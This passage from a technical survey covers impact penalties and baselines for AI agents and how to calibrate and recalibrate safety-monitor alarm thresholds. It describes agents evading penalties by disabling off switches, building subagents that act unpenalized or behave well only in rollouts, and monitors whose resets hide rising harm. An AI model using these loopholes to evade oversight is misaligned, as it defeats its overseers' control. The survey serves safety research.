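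Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), combines the stepwise baseline with absolute differences. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which don't have to include the correct one. For each function i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could earn under that function after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares the action with the no-op:

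penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

AUP reward = r − λ × penalty / scale

Suppose the agent could earn 10 points under one auxiliary function and 20 under another after doing nothing. An action that changes these to 8 and 23 has a penalty of 2 + 3 = 5. Dividing this penalty by the scale of 30 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a reduction in reward of about 0.11 points.

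The auxiliary functions can be random, because spilled paint or a broken machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one the designer meant. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random functions but found that five were enough.

λ has a natural upper limit in these environments. Reaching the goal is worth 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing under any auxiliary function. The scaled penalty is then 1, and the goal is worth only 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agents never finished the task.

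The off switch again shows why rollouts matter. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. If the agent does nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If the comparison were with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

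The AUP experiments tested agents in five gridworlds and then changed one design choice at a time. The agents had to avoid trapping a crate (options), bumping into a person (damage), disabling the off switch (correction), returning a rescued vase to its belt (offset) and stopping a pallet on its way to a person (interference). In the correction test, an agent that leaves the switch alone can't finish its task, which is the outcome the designers want.

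| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
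| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The failures are the ones we would expect from the arguments. The inaction baseline causes offsetting, and the starting-state baseline causes interference. Relative reachability, tested here with the inaction baseline and a penalty only for decreases in reachability, fails the two tests we would expect it to fail given those choices. Turner and colleagues think it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and absolute differences.

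The two teams wrote their experiments separately, and their results mostly agree. One exception is the off-switch test with the starting-state baseline, where Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The evidence for the stepwise baseline's success in that test comes from one team's planning agent, which had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead.

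*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents. Q-values are impractical to compute for these agents, so the method uses scores from several overseers instead. It compares each proposed action with a cautious one, such as deferring to a person.

### A world in which the AI was never switched on

In a gridworld, the designer supplies the no-op. In the real world, someone has to decide what doing nothing means. Before either of these methods, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed comparing the actual world with one in which nobody had successfully switched the AI on. Their AI maximizes

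U = u − μ × R

where u is the task's utility, R measures impact and μ is the weight on it. They put an upper limit on u, so that a huge gain on the task can't outweigh a huge impact, and none on R.

R compares the probabilities of future worlds given that the AI is on with their probabilities given that it is off. The latter would be undefined if the AI were certain to start. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore send the start signal through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The baseline is the world in which the gas blocks the signal.

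This differs from a no-op policy because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent can influence its surroundings just by being present. For example, people may walk around a motionless robot. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box, mainly so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on. They also note that the engineers would probably notice the blocked signal and try again, which would put a running AI in the baseline world. The AI would have to leave such later attempts out of its calculation.

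The comparison also needs a suitable level of detail. A world with a running AI always differs from one without it if both are described atom by atom. KL divergence does not help, because it is infinite when one distribution assigns probability 1 to the AI being on and the other assigns probability 1 to it being off. Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. They hope that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of these variables.

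Setting μ is harder than choosing β in a gridworld, where a failed run does no harm. A developer could start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to acting dangerously, and that there may be no safe value in between.

They also point out that the AI calculates R with its own probability estimates, so an AI that could modify how it makes those estimates could change its own baseline. Even if R is small for each system, many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. If each new AI takes the world left by the earlier ones as its baseline, the same ratchet occurs. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs, but they call this a patch for one problem, not a proof that there are no others.

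## Harm that an inaction baseline treats as normal

The stepwise inaction baseline did best in the gridworlds, where the agent could usually stop acting at any moment without danger. In many real tasks stopping is less safe, because the agent has to keep acting once it has started or clean up after itself. The baseline state in such tasks can itself contain the harm, in which case d is small or zero.

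### When doing nothing is dangerous

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where the car crashes if the agent stops acting at any point. A crash would also spill the coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it while driving safely. If the penalty measures absolute differences from the baseline, even keeping the coffee in its cup counts as a deviation. A commenter on the forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes that inaction rollouts can penalize every turn of the wheel, since each one prevents the crash that inaction would cause.

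A baseline that assumes the agent has done nothing since the start solves the problem if the car was parked when the agent took over, because the coffee would still be in its cup. It fails if a person hands over control on a highway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring continuous control need a default policy that is known to be safe, and that designing one is an open problem. "Follow the road" would work for the car, but impact measures are supposed to work without task-specific instructions.

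Lindner and colleagues find a similar fault in the rollouts. If an agent jumps and the rollout assumes it then does nothing, it can't prepare to land, so the penalty includes a fall that would never happen. They suggest having the rollouts follow the agent's current policy instead.

### Damage the agent could still prevent

In another example, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. Suppose the agent gains 50 points for reaching the store, loses 10 if the vase breaks, and loses 1 for the time it takes to close the door.

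| Behaviour | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Close the door | 50 − 10 − 1 = 39 | 50 − 1 = 49 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty. If the method counts absolute differences, closing the door adds another 10 points to the penalty, because it saves a vase that would have broken by default.

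Krakovna describes a more serious case. An agent driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent incurs the penalty for the collision when it accelerates. After that, the inaction baseline includes the collision, so braking counts as a deviation from it.

### Which changes an agent should undo

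Closing the door is a form of offsetting, the behaviour that the stepwise baseline was meant to remove. Lindner and colleagues argue that offsetting is bad in some cases and necessary in others, depending on why the agent made the change. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt defeats the purpose of the task, but the agent opened the door only as a means to an end, and closing it prevents damage. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting and the stepwise baseline encourages neither, so they call for a new baseline.

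Krakovna and colleagues would rather keep the inaction baseline and correct the task reward, so that the agent is rewarded in every state where the task is complete instead of only at the moment of completion. In the conveyor-belt example, the agent lost 2 points per step because the rescued vase differed from its baseline state. A reward of 3 points for every step with an intact vase would remove the incentive to put it back on the belt. Designers can reasonably be expected to say what a finished task looks like, even though they can't list everything the agent should leave alone.

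Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished state. Some tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. And an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Vika also proposes a hybrid that restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The rescued vase immediately becomes part of the baseline, while the open door still counts as a deviation until the agent reaches the store. The hybrid requires the reward to come only when a task is complete, and it needs rollouts at every restart to catch delayed harm. The baseline also depends on the reward being correct, since an agent that gets the reward through an exploit restarts the baseline too.

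Naiff and Goel consider another compromise, in which the agent plans a block of steps and compares the result with the same number of steps of inaction. The agent would then have a reason to close the door within the block, but no reason to reverse changes from long ago. The penalty still misses harm that occurs after the block ends.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others. The agent would not offset effects that follow from reaching the goal, but could offset its other effects. This would give the right answer in both vase examples. However, someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

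### The future-tasks method

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method, which rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, starts from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Each future task is to reach some particular state. If the agent needs Nᵢ(s) steps to complete task i from its current state s, the basic reward is

β × D × average over all tasks of γ^Nᵢ(s)

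where γ is the discount factor and β is the weight on future tasks. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before then.

To avoid encouraging interference, the full method replaces the exponent with the larger of two step counts:

γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

Here s′ is the state that a default policy would have reached by now if it had run since the start of the episode. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the default policy would have left some task 5 steps away. An agent that is 10 steps away gets 0.90 for that task instead of 0.95, and an agent that has made the task impossible gets 0. An agent that is 2 steps away still gets 0.95, so it gains nothing by improving on the default. In the door example, tasks that need the vase remain possible under the default policy, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

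The experiments compared this method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode in four gridworlds. In the last two, the agent collected coins among movable boxes, and could get them faster by pushing boxes into places where they would be permanently stuck.

| Added reward | Vase | Box | Coins, two boxes | Coins, three boxes |
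|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the reward for returning to the start was lost regardless and gave the agent no reason to spare the boxes. The exact future-tasks method avoided every side effect in the environments where it could run. The network version, which might scale, avoided about two-thirds of them in the hardest environment. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent do its task. A developer could do the same, whereas the earlier experiments chose β with a hidden safety score. However, none of these environments contained a delayed effect like the open door, so only the argument supports the claim that the method encourages useful offsetting.

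The default policy is meant to represent what happens without the agent's intervention, whether or not that is safe. Krakovna and colleagues assume that someone supplies this policy and leave the choice of it to later work. If the default policy leads to a car crash, the reward doesn't count tasks that need an intact car, so the agent has no reason to keep those tasks possible.

### When every action has large effects

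A baseline can also make a useful agent do nothing. Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic environment, small disturbances grow until the world after almost any action differs greatly from the world after inaction. Even walking across a yard eventually changes the weather. A strong penalty for that difference then rules out every action. A penalty weak enough to let the agent work may no longer prevent real harm, because the measure doesn't distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane.

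This matters mainly when the environment is sensitive to common actions such as moving. Sensitivity to firing a weapon would do little harm, since most tasks don't require it. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent is penalized only for effects on the weather that it can foresee. Describing the world in broader terms helps only partly, since a broad description would still show changes in the weather.

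Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories. If a robot's walk changes tomorrow's weather but not the forecast, the robot would receive no penalty. But an example in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper suggests a problem with this approach. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone when they would break the vase, and should not break it itself when they wouldn't. An agent that always stopped the person, and then broke the vase itself one time in ten, would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that occasion, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator, because nobody can replay the same chance events in the real world.

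### Helpers that act while the agent does nothing

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, describes how an agent can get around the baseline without needing a delay or an accident, by building a second agent and then no longer acting itself.

The original example is in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot earns a reward when a blue button at the end of a very long corridor is pressed. If the robot enters one of the alcoves along the corridor, it gains the power to teleport, which represents becoming dangerously powerful. To discourage this, the designer adds an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot's penalty is the change in how much auxiliary reward it could earn, as in attainable utility preservation.

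Suppose the red button is worth 1 point and γ is 0.9. When the robot is two moves from an alcove, it is three moves from the red button, so the button's discounted value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Moving one step closer raises that value to 0.9², or 0.81, and incurs a penalty of 0.08. If the penalty has enough weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor, staying exactly two moves from the nearest alcove.

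Now suppose there are parts for a second robot nearby. Building it doesn't change how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so there is no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever, while the second enters an alcove and teleports to the blue button. Because the first robot's last action is always the no-op, everything the second robot does also happens in the stepwise baseline. The actual state and the baseline are therefore identical, and d is zero.

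Armstrong finds that using a baseline of inaction since the start closes part of this loophole. An agent can't use a helper to evade a measure of the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's broad variables, because the measure includes the helper's effects. A helper also doesn't let the agent evade a penalty for losing abilities. But the agent can often use a helper to evade a penalty for gaining abilities, because that penalty covers only what the agent itself could do. Including the helper's abilities would require deciding what the helper could have done, which Armstrong compares to asking what would have happened if a rolling boulder had decided to turn south.

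The agent may not need a helper to avoid the penalty. For example, a robot that disables its own ability to turn towards the red button can then walk past the button without a penalty, because it has given up an option it never meant to use. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it. A commenter on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* makes the related point that an agent has a reason to work through people if the baseline doesn't hold it responsible for their reactions.

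### Repairs to the subagent problem

Inaction rollouts can detect a helper because they predict what it will do after the first robot stops. Looking one step ahead isn't enough, because the first robot can program the helper to wait two turns. The commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that with longer rollouts, the designer can choose auxiliary rewards that a helper is bound to trigger. One example is a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the helper existed. In this example, the world would stay in that state if the robot did nothing and there were no helper. It doesn't stay there once the helper exists, so building the helper incurs a penalty.

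Armstrong replied that this requires defining a subagent, which may be impossible. The commenter answered that the designer only has to identify the starting state. Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. The robot incurs this penalty only once, and a designer who wants any work done has to allow some impact, so building a helper may still be the way to finish the task with the least penalty. The commenter agreed that the two penalties have to be compared. Armstrong also observed that the rollouts change what the penalty forbids. The first robot is not allowed to gain the ability to reach the red button, but the helper only has to stay off it, so the helper can learn to teleport.

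In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong considers rollouts that follow some policy other than inaction. The first robot can program the helper to behave well if the first robot follows that policy, and to act without restriction otherwise. The first robot then does nothing, so the helper is unrestricted in reality but behaves well in the rollouts. A commenter doubted that a helper could keep every auxiliary value at its baseline level without staying idle. Armstrong answered that the helper has to match those levels only in the hypothetical case, and that the first robot can signal which case is real. The trick fails if the baseline and the rollouts use the same policy, so a designer who replaces inaction with safe driving has to do so in both.

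Another proposal uses the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary function, because an agent that gets better at its task always gets better at earning that reward. Critics object that this gives up the protection random auxiliary functions provide against ordinary side effects.

Armstrong worked out these cases by hand in small worlds with one auxiliary reward. Armstrong acknowledges that more auxiliary rewards would put more constraints on a helper, but a more capable agent would also have more ways to satisfy them. The examples show that the penalty does not rule out helpers, but they do not show how often a trained agent would discover one.

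### Whether any baseline is natural

In an online discussion, the researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether there is a right baseline to find. Shah suggested that when people call something impactful, they are comparing it with what they expected.

One reply was that we should isolate a person's impact by comparing events with what would have happened if that person had done nothing. If one passenger on a crowded bus steps on your foot and another steals your wallet, the first passenger's impact is only the sore foot. Shah answered with the example of traffic. Normal driving has almost no impact on you compared with what you expected, but compared with a world in which the other drivers suddenly do nothing, every driver who stays awake has an enormous impact on you by not causing a pileup.

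The reply suggested comparing each driver with one who had never left the garage. Shah objected that the roads in that baseline would be empty, so everyone would count as constantly affecting you by keeping you from driving at 120 miles per hour. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, since human lives aren't divided into episodes. But the reply pointed out that expectations are counterfactuals too. They are subjective, hard to elicit and sometimes contradictory. Shah agreed, and concluded that perhaps no natural baseline exists. Shah had offered expectations as an account of what people mean by impact and had no way to turn them into code.

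If Shah is right, choosing a default means choosing which harms to attribute to the agent, and the designer has to justify that choice. In the comments on Vika's post, one reader asked whether the baseline should distinguish good defaults from bad ones, such as killing a pedestrian. Vika replied that it should represent what happens by default, because specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment. Turner suggested training a simpler, "dumber" policy and using its actions as the default. Such a policy could keep the car on the road, and if the developer froze it before training the main agent, that agent could not change it. But like any frozen reference policy, it would keep whatever bad behavior it started with.

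### Choosing the default for language-model agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is. The agent compares its beliefs about the world before and after its action, using the imaginary no-op only as a reference. This avoids having to predict what would happen by default, but changes the agent didn't cause can then count as impact. Turner had warned that comparing with the current state gives an agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown, since being shut down changes so much. Nayebi's design ranks low impact below obeying people and preserving the off switch. Nayebi also proves a bound on the probability of safety violations for agents that create other agents, provided that errors in learning and planning are small.

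The system that Overman and Bayati built for language-model agents chooses the action with the highest value of

U(action) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(default)|

where U is the main agent's own score and each qᵢ is the score of one overseer, such as a smaller model. An action that every overseer rates as much safer than the default therefore incurs the same penalty as one they rate as equally more dangerous. After each action, the system updates λ:

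new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here η is the step size, α is the target rate of harm, and the loss is 1 for a fully harmful outcome and 0 for a harmless one. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a fully harmful outcome raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless outcomes reverse the increase from one harmful outcome.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof relies on the agent always choosing the default when λ is large enough, so the default must itself be safe enough. As the default, the designer may choose a "do nothing" action, the action with the least known harm, or the one on which the overseers' scores vary least. If the default is to let go of the steering wheel, each crash raises λ and makes the next crash more likely.

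In their experiments on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. The method also reduced ethical violations in the text-based games of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, and in both settings the violation rate came close to the target. The software problems were independent, so damage from one could not carry over into the next.

A longer-running agent could carry damage over into its baseline. Suppose a coding agent proposes a script that deletes old backups every night. The overseers can object at that point, but if they miss it and the agent installs the script, it will still be running when the agent defers to a person the next day. The default outcome then includes the deletions. The designer has fixed the default action, but its consequences depend on a state that the agent has already changed. Anchoring the baseline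 would also require a record of the state before the agent began and a decision about which later changes people have accepted.

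## Recalibrating the alarm threshold of a monitor

A monitor scans the prompts, replies or actions that pass through an AI system and flags those that a person or a stricter check should examine. Unlike the designer of an impact measure, its operator can inspect the records that define normal traffic, but must decide which records to use and when to replace them.

### From a score to an alarm

Most monitors score each item by how suspicious it is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The score may be the probability of harm that a second language model assigns to a text, or it may come from a probe, a small classifier that takes the monitored model's internal activations as input. Lowering the threshold increases recall, the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, but also the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags.

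To choose τ, the operator scores a calibration set and places the threshold so that a chosen share α of the scores lies above it:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores

With 10,000 examples and α = 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th-highest score.

The rate that α controls depends on the calibration set. It is the false-positive rate if someone has checked that every example is harmless, but if the set is last month's unchecked traffic, it is the share of all traffic, harmful or not, that the monitor flags. Using recent traffic takes less work because nobody has to check it, and the two thresholds are nearly the same while harmful items are very rare.

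*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical frameworks and finds that one calibrated threshold, applied at every step of a model's output, is simple and effective. The threshold adds almost no computation, but the quality of the underlying score limits how well the monitor can work.

A calibration set also has to be large enough. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for a threshold set on m independent safe examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

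false-positive rate ≤ α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

For 10,000 examples, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the bound is 2.4%. The typical error is much smaller, about 0.1 percentage points, because the bound covers every possible threshold at once. With 200 examples, a 1% threshold depends on the two highest scores. According to the paper, controlling false positives also does not limit the share of harmful items the monitor misses.

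### How a reset can hide a rise in harm

Suppose harmless items have scores that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and harmful items have scores that follow a bell curve centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless items and about 75% of harmful ones.

Harmful items then grow from almost nothing to 5% of traffic. If the operator leaves the threshold alone, the monitor flags 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 75%, or about 4.7% of all items, and the jump from 1% is easy to see. If the operator resets the threshold to flag 1% of all recent traffic, the threshold rises to 3.85, the alarm rate stays at 1%, and recall falls to about 20%.

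| Harmful share of traffic | Alarm rate, fixed threshold | Recall, fixed threshold | Recall, threshold reset to flag 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 75% | 74% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 75% | 63% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 75% | 20% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 75% | 10% |

If a monitor may flag only 1% of items and 5% are harmful, even a perfect monitor catches only a fifth of the harmful items, so a better score would not help much. The effect resembles the normalization of deviance, except that nobody has to judge the harm acceptable.

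The rise in harmful traffic still increases the share of alarms that are genuine. When 0.1% of traffic is harmful, about 7% of alarms are genuine under either threshold. When 5% is harmful, 80% are genuine under the fixed threshold and more than 99% under the reset one. An operator would notice this by recording the outcome of each review, but not by watching only the alarm rate.

Any behaviour that enters the calibration data can shift the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers in the calibration data usually make a detector miss more outliers.

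### Good reasons to recalibrate

A threshold can also become wrong when nothing harmful has happened. Suppose a service opens in a new country, and the monitor gives harmless items in the new language an average score of 0.5 instead of 0. The old threshold then flags 3.4% of them. The alarm rate would rise by the same amount if 3.2% of the original traffic had turned harmful, so the operator can't tell from the rate alone which has happened.

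Moving the threshold to 2.83 brings the false-positive rate for the new users back to 1%. Recall stays at 75% if harmful items in that language also score 0.5 higher, but falls to 57% if their scores haven't changed. The operator needs harmful examples in that language to find out which is the case.

A new version of the monitored model can have a similar effect. It may phrase harmless replies differently, and a probe trained on the old version's activations may score the new version's unreliably.

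A team that can review only 1,000 of 100,000 items a day can't work through 4,700 alarms, so it is reasonable to raise the threshold for review. But the operator can keep counting the items that exceed the old threshold. The team would then know that about 3,700 alarms a day go unexamined, and could ask for more reviewers or restrict the system.

### How much the calibration set matters in practice

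Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the threshold of each of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a pool of prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS pool flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

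Karne had filtered both pools the same way, but 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts. More than a quarter of the LMSYS prompts also contained markers in place of personal information.

The choice of pool greatly affected recall. Karne also had 344 harmful requests that the protected model would answer in some form. Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, missed 245 of them with the WildChat threshold and 330 with the LMSYS threshold.

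A threshold can give inconsistent verdicts even on a fixed set of prompts. Another guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, gave many scores so close to the maximum of 1 that its 1% threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise then changed the verdicts on 17% to 25% of requests from one run to the next. Karne took the majority verdict from three runs.

The gap is wider when the calibration prompts don't come from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internal signals to recognize attempts to bypass its safety training. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of those, depending on the model it protected. The table shows the results for a simpler detector, a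 linear probe.

| Protected model | Harmless user prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, user-prompt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rates close to 5% but also reduced detection, which fell from 96.5% to 57.0% for MTK on Llama 2. The Dolly calibration set had only 200 prompts, so chance alone could have pushed a false-positive rate to about 9%. But for MTK, equally small samples of real users' prompts gave lower false-positive rates than Dolly did, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number.

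This loss of detection differs from the one in the worked example because the new calibration prompts were harmless. The detector had caught 96.5% of attacks only by flagging almost a quarter of ordinary users' prompts, rather than the intended 5%. Recalibration corrected the mistaken reference and showed how well the detector worked at the intended false-positive rate.

Small changes in a threshold can also determine whether a monitor detects a whole category of attack. For one category on Llama 2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The scores in that category lay close together, just below the threshold.

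### Testing for change against a reference period

An operator can test for a change directly by comparing new traffic with traffic from a drift-free reference period, instead of inferring the change from the alarm rate.

An ordinary statistical test accumulates false alarms if the operator keeps repeating it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives the example of a daily check at the 5% level, which will raise about 18 false alarms in a year when nothing changes. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

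One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on each new observation at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however long the betting continues, so the test raises an alarm at 20 units.

Farran uses this idea to monitor forecasts without a clean reference period. The method ranks each new observation among all earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 ordinary observations are followed by a new kind that always scores higher. The first of these ranks above everything before it. After 1,000 of the new kind, they make up half the comparison set, and the next one can rank anywhere in the top half. After 9,000, it can rank anywhere in the top 90%, which looks almost normal. As Farran notes, the test has to detect the change before this signal fades.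 It also detects only changes, so a forecaster that was badly calibrated from the start raises no alarm.

A frozen reference prevents the signal from fading. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen set from the start of the stream. The test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. To set the alarm limit, Leong ran the test on 50 streams without any shift and took the 97th percentile of the largest gaps.

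In 800 test runs with four safety classifiers, the change was detected in 86.8% of runs while a matching run without a change raised no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 items on average. However, each stream switched abruptly and completely from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In the worked example, where only 5% of traffic turns harmful, the largest gap is 0.043, and distinguishing it from chance would take a window of roughly 1,000 items. Counting scores above the old threshold is more sensitive, because the expected count in 1,000 items rises from 10 to 47.

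A frozen reference can also be unrepresentative. Leong found that the KS test raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic until it was recalibrated on traffic of that kind.

### A reference that absorbs each new harm

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested a system that updates its reference after every alarm it resolves. The system estimates how likely each safety classifier verdict is to be wrong, and a sequential test compares how often doubtful verdicts occur with their rate in drift-free traffic.

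In the detection test, material from one new category of harm at a time rose steadily from zero to 30% of traffic over 19,000 items. All 100 runs raised an alarm, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point about 420 items from the new category had passed through. On unchanged traffic, 14 of 90 runs raised false alarms. A KS test on scores also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms in 90 runs.

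After an alarm, the system obtains labels for a sample of items and uses them to repair its error estimates. It accepts a repair only if recall and the rate of wrongly blocked items stay within five percentage points of the earlier standard on held-out examples. The system then adds the new category to the reference at its share of traffic when the alarm sounded. This update is reasonable because the repaired system has met the standard on the new mix of traffic, and the operator doesn't need repeated alarms about the same change.

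Sandoval and Topcu then ran five chains, each introducing several categories in succession. In two of them, the last category raised no alarm. One was the fourth in its chain and the other the fifth, and the reference already contained the earlier categories. By the end of the longest chain, attack material made up more than half of the reference mixture. Without an alarm, the system requested no labels, so nobody could confirm whether the last category was doing harm. Each repair had passed its check, but the successive updates had left the test unable to detect the next change.

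### When the alarm limit belongs to a different comparison

A monitor with a well-chosen reference still gives false alarms if the operator calculates its alarm threshold for the wrong comparison. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation of AI agents at a bank. The monitor turns each record of an agent's reasoning into a list of 128 numbers. Its baseline is the average of 500 validation records, and it measures the distance from that baseline to the average of the latest 100 records.

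A common way to find the normal range of such a distance is to split the 500 baseline records into halves and compare them. But an average of 100 records is noisier than an average of 250. The expected distance is proportional to the sum of one over each sample size:

- two halves of the baseline: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
- baseline and recent records: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

A normal agent's distance is therefore about 50% larger than the expected distance between the halves. A limit meant to flag 5% of normal cases is only about 20% above that expected distance, because chance variations in the 128 numbers largely average out. Normal agents exceeded this limit about 90% of the time.

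For lower-risk agents with only 50 baseline records, the limit is too high instead, because halves of 25 records are noisier than the real comparison. One agent whose reasoning had drifted substantially received only a mild warning.

The solution is to set the limit using comparisons like those the monitor will make in use. Narayanan and Nagaraj repeatedly drew one sample of 500 and another of 100 from the baseline records, and set the limit from the distances between the two samples. With limits set this way, the monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten normal ones. Because the records were synthetic and the alterations large, the simulation is better evidence about the calibration error than about how well the monitor would detect drift in real agents.

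### Adaptive conformal inference

Some methods recalibrate after every observation. A well-known one is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed for forecasts in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Ordinary conformal prediction turns a forecast into a set of plausible answers. It uses past errors to make the set just large enough that the true answer falls outside it with a chosen probability α, such as 10%. This works if future data resemble past data.

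When it doesn't, the adaptive method changes the level it uses, αₜ, after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the true answer fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next set larger. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Overman and Bayati's rule for adjusting the penalty on a language-model agent works much the same way.

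Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses over T steps approaches the target:

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

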